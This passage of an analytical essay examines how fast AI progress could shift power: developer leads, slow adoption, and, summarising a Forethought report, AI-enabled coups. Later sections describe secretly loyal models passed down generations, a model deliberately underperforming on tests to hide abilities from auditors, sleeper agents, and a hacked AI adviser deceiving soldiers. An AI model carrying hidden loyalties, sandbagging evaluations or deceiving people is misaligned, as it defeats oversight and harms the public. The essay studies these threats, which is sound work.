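Christiano's prediction has held up better so far. AI that can't yet replace a researcher is already valuable, and several companies sell it. But *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that world output is a poor measure of a takeoff, because AI may be a tiny part of the economy until shortly before it dominates. Suppose AI makes up 1 percent of output and grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. Total output rises by 7 percent in the first year, 22 percent in the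 second and 79 percent in the third, and more than triples in the fourth, even though AI grows at the same rate throughout.

For the same reason, power could shift before the change shows up in economic data. An AI system that was very good at breaking into computers would matter to every army in the world but add almost nothing to world output.

### Many minds, perhaps with one owner

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further than Hanson in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think the idea of a single mind lifting itself to superintelligence is almost certainly wrong. They attribute the earlier steps in the growth of intelligence, including language, writing and bureaucracy, to new ways of combining minds. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't know what they did for the wider economy, but the accounting system still worked.

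They also draw on experiments with reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. When these models work through a problem, their text resembles a debate among people with different views who question and check one another. This behaviour increased during training that rewarded only correct answers. Researchers then strengthened this behaviour and concluded that it accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems.

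Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow like a city, through the interaction of billions of people with far more AI agents. They may well be right about how the work gets done, but a society of agents can belong to one company, so we can infer little about who would control it from evidence that good reasoning is social. The millions of automated researchers that Chan and colleagues imagine would all run on one developer's chips and take instructions from the same few managers. The debate in DeepSeek-R1 likewise takes place within a single model's output.

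The argument is stronger against the idea of a leader who needs nobody else. If the best systems improve by dealing with large numbers of outside people and firms, a developer that keeps those systems to itself will learn more slowly, though nobody knows by how much. But a closed society of agents may do best in AI research, because that field can supply much of its own feedback.

### What a three-month lead is worth

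The 17-month example from Chan and colleagues can be used to calculate how acceleration widens a lead. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. At the starting pace, software efficiency (A) doubles every 4.5 months, so a three-month lead is worth a factor of 2^(3/4.5), or about 1.6. The leader could therefore run about 1.6 times as many automated researchers on the same number of chips.

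The later gap comes from solving the growth equation. With λ − β at 0.39 and A starting at 1, the quantity A^(−0.39) falls in a straight line, by about 0.0526 a month. The pace of progress is proportional to A^0.39, so the leader is progressing ten times as fast as at the start when A^(−0.39) has fallen to 0.1. The follower is where the leader was three months earlier, at 0.1 + 3 × 0.0526, or about 0.258. The leader's efficiency divided by the follower's is therefore

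(0.258 / 0.1)^(1/0.39) ≈ 11

This calculation uses 4.5 months as the length of the whole first doubling, as Chan and colleagues do. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the pace at the start, the first doubling finishes a little sooner and the factor is about 14. The table uses the first interpretation and adds some other leads.

| Length of lead | Efficiency gap at today's pace | Gap when the leader reaches ten times that pace |
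|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 3 times |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 1.9 times | 18 times |
| 12 months | 6.3 times | 165 times |

An elevenfold gap in efficiency is large but probably not overwhelming. It equals about 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the conversion from Cunningham and colleagues, which is the same as the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. It is also about a third of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, by the rule of thumb from Davidson and colleagues. The leader's AI could do a good deal that the follower's could not, but the follower would still have a very capable system.

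One month later, the equation gives a gap of about 43, up from eleven, because the curve is approaching vertical. By then, real progress would probably be slower than the equation predicts, since no developer can shorten its training runs and tests without limit.

The calculation also assumes that the follower copies nothing, that software can improve without limit, and that the developers have equal skill and equal numbers of chips. On these assumptions the follower is always three months behind, so the leader has only three months to use any new ability before the follower has it too. If software did have a limit, the follower would reach it three months after the leader and the gap would close.

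Unequal chips could matter more than a head start. Suppose two developers start with equally efficient software, but one has half as many chips and so makes progress half as fast at any given level of efficiency. After 17 months, the developer with more chips is progressing at ten times its starting pace, and its software is about 80 times as efficient as its rival's. It also has twice as many chips to run that software on. The rival would need another 17 months to reach the same efficiency.

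### What narrows a lead, and what widens it

Developers that fall behind have many ways to catch up. Ideas spread when researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. A rival can pay to use a leader's model and train its own on the answers, which is called distillation. It can also steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and close most of the gap at once if it has enough chips to run the model. In 2008 Hanson expected leaks and shared standards to limit inequality between developers.

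Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how fast capabilities spread. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, a figure cited by Chan and colleagues. At today's pace, a four-month lead makes the leader 1.9 times as efficient, but the same lead would make it 18 times as efficient by the time its progress was ten times as fast. Open models would therefore seem to be falling rapidly behind during an explosion even if they stayed four months behind throughout.

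Some methods take longer to spread. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training about a year after OpenAI did. The method spread, as Hanson would expect, and the two companies remained close competitors. The same delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion could leave the slower company's software 165 times less efficient.

Copying limits how many months ahead a leader can be, however fast progress becomes. If rivals always learned the leader's methods within a month, the leader could never be more than a month ahead, and its elevenfold advantage would shrink to threefold. To keep its full three-month lead, the leader would have to hide everything it had found in those three months. By the tenfold point, that would be about 16 months' worth of discoveries at today's pace.

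Automation could make those discoveries easier to hide. Human researchers spread ideas when they change jobs or go to conferences, which automated researchers don't do. A laboratory that needs only a few human managers also has fewer people who could leak its discoveries. At the 2011 debate, held at the trading firm Jane Street, Yudkowsky suggested that AI projects might resemble financial firms, which don't show competitors their key insights.

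A developer could also keep its best model to itself. Rivals then couldn't use it in their research or train their own models on its outputs, and might not know it existed. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use new systems internally first, so they could automate much of AI research without outsiders seeing it. Comparisons of public models may therefore understate how far ahead the leading developer is.

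However, a developer that withheld its best model from sale would lose customers to competitors, along with income that helps to buy the chips for the next model. Withholding the model makes most sense if the explosion is short and the developer already has the chips it needs. In a longer explosion that depended on new hardware, the developer would need the income.

Chips are the hardest advantage to copy. A rival can use a stolen algorithm the next day, but to double its computing power it has to wait for factories and power stations. In a software-driven explosion, no developer's stock of chips grows much, so developers mostly keep the shares they started with. A large lead in chips could therefore last. If a developer leads only in ideas, rivals with similar numbers of chips would probably catch up.

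### From a fast takeoff to a decisive advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that whether one project pulls far ahead depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leading project's head start over the next. If the takeoff lasts days and the lead is several months, the leader finishes before anyone else has started and may gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none is likely to pull far ahead. If the takeoff's length is between these extremes, either outcome is possible.

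Davidson and colleagues think a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days is now very unlikely. Chips are limited and a new leading model takes about three months to train, so even under very aggressive assumptions a takeoff would last months. They add that the language models of early 2025 were arguably already human-level by the standards of the older discussion, but superintelligence had not followed.

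By this comparison, several developers are then more likely to stay in contention than one is to pull far ahead, at least if they have similar numbers of chips. In the 17-month example, when the leader is progressing at ten times its starting speed, a developer three months behind is well into its own explosion, at nearly four times its starting speed.

A small lead could still be decisive if it crossed an important threshold. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that would wait if it could hide only 95 percent of its activity from its operators, but would act if it could hide all of it. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, where an attacker doesn't have to build new factories first. In fields where defence is easier than attack, better AI could instead make the balance of power more stable.

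Being first also doesn't guarantee dominance. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take control of the world. But a small stock of bombs was a much narrower advantage than a lead across all of science and technology would be. Chan and colleagues think the prospect of such a lead could push rivals to threaten or take pre-emptive action, which might stop the leader but start a war.

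### Which countries would gain

An intelligence explosion in software alone would concentrate power the most, because it would depend on the fewest countries. Davidson and colleagues think a large enough one could leave power with a single country, or even a single company.

How far one developer could pull ahead also depends on the size of the software explosion. If software stalled after a thousandfold gain, rivals would later reach the same point, and developers would then compete on chips and factories. A millionfold gain could give the leader a head start in that competition as well.

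Spreading power among more countries might not make it more accountable. Davidson and colleagues think that an explosion that depends on industry could favour authoritarian governments, which may be more willing to allow rapid construction and better able to keep savings high enough to pay for it. They mention China and Saudi Arabia as countries that might expand quickly.

One country could in principle outgrow the rest without taking anything from them. If two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. But if AI and robots make growth speed up as an economy gets bigger, the larger economy grows faster and the ratio increases. With the exponent from the software example, an economy that started twice as large as its rival would be about 37 times as large by the time its own growth rate had risen tenfold.

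Nobody knows the right exponent for a whole economy, and the calculation again leaves out copying and trade, which would both be hard to avoid. The Taiwanese and Dutch firms that American developers rely on could demand a share of the gains, and a country that cut itself off from such suppliers would slow its own growth. An American software explosion could reduce this dependence by getting more out of the chips already in the country, but the dependence would remain as long as growth needed new chips.

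### Forecasts

In a 2025 pilot survey by METR, AI experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029 at 20 percent. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, put it at 8 percent. METR has since estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, so a threefold acceleration now looks closer.

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

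The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts cover timing but not how far ahead the leader would be. If progress held steady at three times today's rate, a three-month lead would equal nine months of progress at today's rate, or a fourfold advantage in efficiency. That could win a developer many customers, but its rivals could probably still catch up unless it also had far more chips.

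## Could slow adoption keep rapid AI progress from changing who holds power?

Slow adoption could keep a developer, even one whose software is eleven times as efficient as its rival's, from quickly gaining power over a whole economy, because thousands of firms, regulators and customers would first have to change how they work. It gives much less protection where a few willing users are enough, as in AI research or computer hacking.

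### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They consider AI normal in the way electricity was, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In their framework, researchers first develop a method, such as language models, and companies turn it into products, such as coding tools. Diffusion, the spread of the technology into use, follows. Early users work out what the products are good for, and then organisations, professions and laws slowly change to suit them. Narayanan thinks this last stage has not really started for AI, even in software engineering.

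In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan uses the example of factories switching from steam to electric power. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine through belts and gears. Owners at first just replaced the steam engine with electric power, which did not work well. The large gains came when they realised they could take power wherever they needed it and rearranged the whole building around the assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently, and the whole process took about 40 years.

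AI spreads most slowly in uses where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 applications of machine learning to decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that nobody can test a complicated model in every situation where it will be used. The software company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis did well in internal checks, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

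Narayanan's research group also found that the accuracy of AI agents rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Ordinary benchmarks don't distinguish between the two. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, in which case a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which would make it nearly useless for work that nobody checks.

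In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss another delay, which comes from having to learn in real conditions. Developers of self-driving cars must wait for data on how the cars fail on the road, and people may not want to be test subjects. Developing such cars took more than two decades. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the long delay to how much data AI needs, which better algorithms could reduce. Needing less data would shorten the learning, but it wouldn't make people more willing to be test subjects.

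Recursive self-improvement is the obvious challenge to this view. In September 2025 AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that Narayanan and Kapoor named after their essay, argued that such self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because improving an AI system's design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. It conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

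In a 2026 keynote, Narayanan supposes, for the sake of argument, that a company achieves recursive self-improvement within a year. He distinguishes this from humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence, and argues that none of the four implies any of the others. A company might announce self-improvement because its model had proposed many small changes, tested them and kept the ones that worked. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", or automatic tuning of settings. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI would be a very different achievement.

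Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to make AI faster and more efficient, because speed and efficiency are easy to measure. Creativity is harder to improve because nobody knows how to test for it. Even a very capable system couldn't cure cancer quickly as long as clinical trials require thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

The cancer example is good evidence that one kind of benefit would come slowly, but weak evidence that power would shift slowly, because clinical trials would not delay a developer that wanted to disable a rival's computers.

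### Weak links

A huge improvement at some tasks can do little for total output when tasks are complements, because the slowest task, or weak link, holds output back. The economist Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies the models of AI research, discusses this in *A.I. and our economic future* (2026). Software engineering is an example. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the job. Engineers also have to decide what to build, then test it, install it and take responsibility for it. If coding and debugging took no time, they would finish only 50% more projects.

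Suppose making a product takes ten tasks, each using a tenth of the labour. AI makes some of the tasks a thousand times as productive and leaves the rest unchanged. The firm keeps the same amount of labour and moves it where it is needed.

| Tasks that AI improves a thousandfold | Output |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 2 times |
| 8 of 10 | 5 times |
| 9 of 10 | 10 times |
| 10 of 10 | 1,000 times |

Improving half the tasks a thousandfold raises output no more than doubling productivity on every task would. As long as even one task needs people, the people who do it can hold up all the other work, so their employer needs their cooperation. When AI takes over that task too, output jumps a hundredfold. An observer could therefore see modest gains for a long time before a very large one, although in practice the last task would probably be automated gradually.

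Weak links also differ from one activity to another. A shortage of electricians could keep a country from building power stations quickly but would hardly slow its hackers.

### Faster algorithms in an ordinary economy

AI research could accelerate without the rest of the economy doing so. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. In their model, only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. A developer's algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while its models became hardly any better at running a hospital.

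When algorithmic efficiency is 1 percent higher, the absolute amount of algorithmic improvement per month rises by E percent. If E is above 1, the percentage growth rate also rises, and progress sustains its own acceleration. E includes the help that AI researchers get from narrow capabilities but excludes broad capabilities.

For broad capabilities to accelerate too, E + s has to be above 1. When algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent, the effect of further efficiency gains on broad capabilities changes by s percent. If good data on messy practical work ran short, for example, each gain in efficiency might improve broad capabilities less than the last, and s would be negative.

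If E = 1.2 and s = −0.3, for example, E is above 1 but E + s is only 0.9. By the time algorithmic efficiency has risen a thousandfold, its percentage growth rate has roughly quadrupled, while that of broad capabilities has halved.

Cunningham and colleagues call this clean division a strong simplification. Much of mathematics and programming has easily checked results, so a narrow acceleration would still affect the economy, though very unevenly. Broad capabilities could also catch up quickly if an AI system used to raise benchmark scores found a way to learn from far fewer examples.

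Hacking is probably one of the narrow capabilities, because it is easy to check whether an attack on a test system worked. So an acceleration too narrow to show up in economic growth could still produce a dangerous weapon.

Slow adoption might limit the loop indirectly, by reducing the money for chips. In a fuller version of the model, better AI raises a developer's revenue, which pays for more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect that even minor obstacles to using new models would slow this process. But investors still provide much of what developers spend, so weak sales would hurt most once investors lost patience. Local opposition can have an effect sooner, and it stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Neither obstacle would do much to slow a software-driven explosion on chips that a developer already owned.

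### Adoption so far

Most of the economy has not yet adopted AI deeply. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share that had not increased.

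Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives for *Firm data on AI* (2026). According to Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten of them said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, which implies a small fall in employment. Executives can usually tell whether AI has already changed their own business, though they may be poor judges of what future models could do.

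Counting users makes adoption look much faster than counting hours of use does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. "AI as Normal Technology" reports that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day.

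The two camps even disagree about how many doctors use chatbots. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The surveys must have counted different things. All these figures on individual use date from 2024 and 2025, when the tools were much weaker.

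A better objection, from the AI Futures Project, is that the most aggressive adopters determine the speed of adoption. It gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it for facts. A hospital would have behaved differently, but other organisations can adopt AI without waiting for hospitals to do so.

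### Who has to adopt it?

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI developers, the government and the military. Developers face little regulation and know best how to use their own models. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, though about three-quarters of US businesses use no AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. But a developer that runs millions of automated researchers on its own chips has deployed AI on a huge scale without any outside customers. The adoption delays they describe would barely apply to that developer, so their framework predicts a new model's effects on law firms much better than its effects inside the company that made it.

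Attackers can move quickly too, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out in their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not of risk. They write that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of getting an organisation to adopt AI. The danger depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

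Unreliability is also much less of a problem for an attacker. A hospital can't rely on an agent that fails unpredictably three times in ten, but a hacker with a thousand targets can use one that fails nine times in ten and still break into a hundred of them.

Kapoor and Narayanan are reassured by earlier programs that found software flaws far faster than any person could. The programs were free to everyone, and defenders made them some of their main tools. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, but think that investment in defence could restore it. Their argument depends on defenders having access to similar AI. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models open to the public are at most a few months behind the best ones, but that delay would matter far more during an intelligence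 explosion.

Other weapons would take longer. A biological attack requires materials, special equipment and practical skill, and software alone can't supply all of these. New missiles or drones need factories, and armies have to learn to use them. Software for intelligence or cyber operations faces fewer of these obstacles. The US Defense Department signed $800 million worth of contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, although the AI Futures Project says it doesn't know in detail how the military uses AI.

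*The mistake of conflating intelligence*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, argues that political power comes less from clever scheming than from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together. President Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and the government gives its president a lot of authority. A president with a brilliant model would already have that kind of authority, but a company with the same model would not.

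The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligent AI could help a developer overcome such obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is little reason to think they are close to the limit of how well it can be done. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on training and tools than on biology, and that AI is one of those tools.

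That dispute is unresolved, but much of politics doesn't require anyone to act against their interests. An official who expects a share of the gains may need little persuading. And if one developer kept the best AI to itself, human ability would not rise evenly, because better tools help only the people who have them.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, but AI's contribution could grow far faster. Each year, the computing power needed to run a model of a given quality falls about tenfold, while the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI systems doing research by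 25 a year.

As a rough calculation, if human research effort grew 4 percent a year, the total over a century would be about 1,240 times the first year's effort. If AI's research effort started equal to humanity's and grew 25-fold a year, it would reach that total in a little over two and a half years. A century's worth of research effort could therefore fit into a decade even if AI's growth slowed considerably or AI researchers wasted much of their time.

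But the calculation covers only thinking. If research also needs slow experiments, they will limit its pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for fields such as drug development and particle physics, but expect much faster progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology. There is therefore a stronger case for expecting a century's worth of new ideas than a century's worth of tested products.

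Rapid AI progress could change who holds power even if adoption is slow. A century's inventions could arrive in ten years and then take decades to reach most factories and hospitals. In the meantime, the best available technology would be enormously more advanced than what most people used. Slow adoption by everyone else would increase the advantage of anyone who could use the inventions early.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

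Events would speed up but human thinking would not, so people would have less time to think through each decision. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second comparison, in which the century takes its normal length but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

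### Slow governments

Elections follow fixed schedules, and trials and lawmaking are slow. If technology moved ten times as fast as it does now, the four years between presidential elections would bring 40 years' worth of change at today's pace. In the two years a regulator might take to write a rule, technology would change as much as it now does in 20. In this case, slow adoption by government would make a developer harder to supervise without holding it back.

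Narayanan and Kapoor generally find slow change reassuring, but they worry about slow government. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. They blame the federal government's weakness on procedures and opportunities to block action that have accumulated over decades. Because the normal process works so badly, many people see unilateral action by the president as the solution. An intelligence explosion would make such action more tempting. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions.

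MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove needless obstacles to using advanced AI before an intelligence explosion starts. But if presidents and armies adopt AI quickly while judges, legislators and auditors don't, faster adoption weakens the checks on the people who most need to be checked. In a survey that the AI Futures Project cites, 51 percent of government employees already used AI daily or several times a week, but we can't tell from that figure whether a court or a legislature could keep up with an executive agency that relied on AI.

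Some delays in adoption also protect the public. As long as AI can't do the work of clerks, police officers and soldiers, a leader who wants to break the law needs their cooperation, which they can refuse.

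## How could a person, company or government use AI to escape the usual checks?

A person, company or government could escape the usual checks by having AI do work that now requires other people's cooperation. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and this gives those people some influence whether or not they can vote.

Suppose an illegal plan needs 100 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody raises the alarm is about 0.6 percent. If the plan needs only five people, that chance is about 77 percent. Real people influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but a leader who could replace most of the 100 with AI would be much more likely to succeed.

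### Why rulers have needed people

The most detailed analysis of this danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI systems to do what earlier coups needed people to do. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt. The report attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The expectation matters because few people will join a coup they think will fail.

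In some countries, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power because the rest of the army stood aside. Forethought concludes that an AI-enabled coup would not require a fully automated army. The argument is less convincing for a stable democracy. Most of the army there would probably not stand aside, so a small automated force would have to defeat the human soldiers or convince them that resistance was hopeless.

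Governments also depend on their citizens for money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies have reliably served human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. Forethought makes a related comparison with the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil or minerals tend to become less accountable to their citizens. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, it would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or content. Strikes would also achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work.

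The word "only" is probably too strong. Norway remained a stable democracy after it found oil, and democracies pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work. But pensioners can defend their pensions by voting, and an election removes a ruler only if officials count the votes honestly and the police and army accept the result. So even citizens who contribute nothing to the economy depend on officials, police and soldiers who can refuse to help a ruler stay in power.

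### AI that obeys one person

Forethought considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that controls robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought acknowledges that such robots would require significant technical progress. It estimates that an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of such a system by 2030 if AI used computation as efficiently as the human brain does. That is far more than the 2 million to 200 million automated researchers that Chan and colleagues calculated for one developer's present chips. But a leader would need only a few million copies to replace the officials of a large government, so the argument does not depend on the higher estimate.

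The report describes three developments that would make coups more likely. The first is AI workforces that are loyal to the head of a government, an army or an AI company. Forethought does not expect such loyalty by default, because there would be pressure to make AI follow the law, especially in the military. But these leaders already have legitimate authority, which would help them argue for AI that obeys them.

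In one of the report's scenarios, a country facing a hostile rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers. The head of state is also commander-in-chief, so the developer trains the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots would then carry out an illegal order in some circumstances. A rule that the law always comes first would help, but it would not settle a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagreed about what the law is.

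A company could run into the same problem with less scrutiny. In another scenario, a developer replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers reject the request because they think such limits would hurt productivity. The system would then help an executive build a hidden loyalty into the next model if no law forbade it.

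Automated soldiers could also be a stronger check than human ones. If a model reliably refused illegal orders, every copy would refuse, and no general could bribe or frighten them. But while thousands of human soldiers each decide whether to obey an order, copies of one model would tend to respond alike. Whoever trained the model would therefore have decided in advance whether the whole army obeyed.

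### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if someone has built it to secretly serve a particular person or group while it appears to work for its owner. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try.

Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In April 2025, when the report appeared, such deception was basic and easy to detect. Training a model to deceive also took a lot of technical work, so it would have been hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing.

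Automated AI research would remove many of those colleagues. An executive could tell obedient AI researchers to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model could do the same to its successors. Eventually, one of those successors might control weapons. An army that tested the weapons carefully could still miss the loyalty, because the company had introduced it several generations earlier and its AI had since worked on passing the tests.

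However, the plan has to work at every stage. If each generation had a 90 percent chance of passing on the loyalty intact and undetected, the chance of getting through five generations would be 59 percent. The first attempt is also the most likely to be caught, because people are probably still working on the models at that point.

Forethought concedes that detection methods will improve too. Whether they improve enough depends largely on who has the better AI and who can see the training data. An auditor whose AI was a year behind the developer's might miss a secret loyalty that an auditor with equally good AI could find. An intelligence explosion would make secret loyalties more dangerous mainly because a developer with a short lead could have far better AI than any outside auditor.

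### Exclusive access

Forethought's third concern is that a few people could have the most powerful AI to themselves. The number of leading developers may shrink as training costs rise. The largest runs were on course to cost more than a billion dollars each by the start of 2027. A government might merge the developers into one national project for security. An intelligence explosion could also let one developer pull far ahead.

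Access to models with few safeguards could also narrow within a developer. In 2025 many employees had it because their research required it. If AI replaced those researchers, only senior leaders might still have it. Companies will probably withhold superhuman hacking or weapons design capabilities from the public for good safety reasons, but a chief executive could demand an exemption in the name of productivity, or a head of state in the name of national security.

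Outsiders might not know how capable these people's AI models are, because when the report appeared, developers did not have to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly in tests, hiding its abilities from auditors and even the developer's own staff.

Each of these developments makes the others easier. Obedient AI researchers could build secret loyalties into other systems, and superior AI would help hide them. A secretly loyal system could help its real master fully while giving everyone else poor advice. The report illustrates this with a fictional Dr Reeves, who runs the only American AI project in 2030. Reeves replaces the project's researchers with personally loyal AI and has that AI build secret loyalties into every later system, including the army's. When the president escalates a conflict with a foreign power,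 Reeves orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

### Routes to a seizure of power

The table shows the main routes Forethought describes. The report does not rank them by how much they depend on an intelligence explosion, so the last column is inferred from its descriptions.

| Route | What it requires | Does it need an intelligence explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| A leader orders automated forces to seize power | Widespread military AI that puts one person's orders above the law | No, though fast progress could rush its deployment |
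| Automated forces obey a secret master | Widespread military AI with a loyalty that tests miss | Not strictly, but automated research and a large lead make it much easier |
| Hackers take over automated forces | Widespread military AI and far better hacking than anyone else's | Probably, unless a government keeps the best hacking AI for a few officials |
| A company or official secretly builds a new force | Automated weapons research and automated factories | Yes, more than any other route |
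| An elected leader dismantles the checks from inside | Cheap AI labour and a leader already in office | No |
| Officers stage a conventional coup with AI's help | Soldiers who rely on AI for advice or information | No, though a lead would help |

The secret build-up is the only military route that doesn't require the state to have automated its own forces first. It is also the hardest to believe, because weapons need factories as well as software. Forethought argues that a company could build most of what it needs openly. In its scenario, a company automates its own research, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories staffed by general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. Only this last step is secret, so the government would have plenty of warning that the company was becoming dangerous,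 though perhaps little time to respond.

An attacker relying on hacking would have to break into many different military systems at nearly the same time, because a partial success would alert the defenders. Forethought thinks this could happen if one company's AI had designed most of the systems, because they might share the same flaws. An army that bought from several suppliers would be harder to disable, unless the suppliers all relied on the same AI.

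A leader already in government would need the least new technology. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every critic for minor offences, watch far more people, and replace officials who might refuse orders or tell the press. Each step could look like ordinary administration, so soldiers might never face a clear choice about whether to support a coup. Many countries have already lost some of their checks this way without AI. A very capable AI adviser would make the strategy more effective, but a leader could begin with much weaker systems.

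Plotters of a conventional military coup could use AI to mislead soldiers about how much support the coup has. In Forethought's scenario, most officers consult the same AI adviser. A handful of plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Soldiers often decide what to do by guessing what other soldiers will do, so the lie could lead enough of them to go along for the coup to succeed. The deception would have to work before units contacted one another by other means.

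Forethought warns that if a coup succeeded in the country that led the world in AI, the new ruler might go on to dominate other countries. The ruler could also replace human allies with AI after the coup, and would then have no supporters to satisfy.

### Could a company overpower a state?

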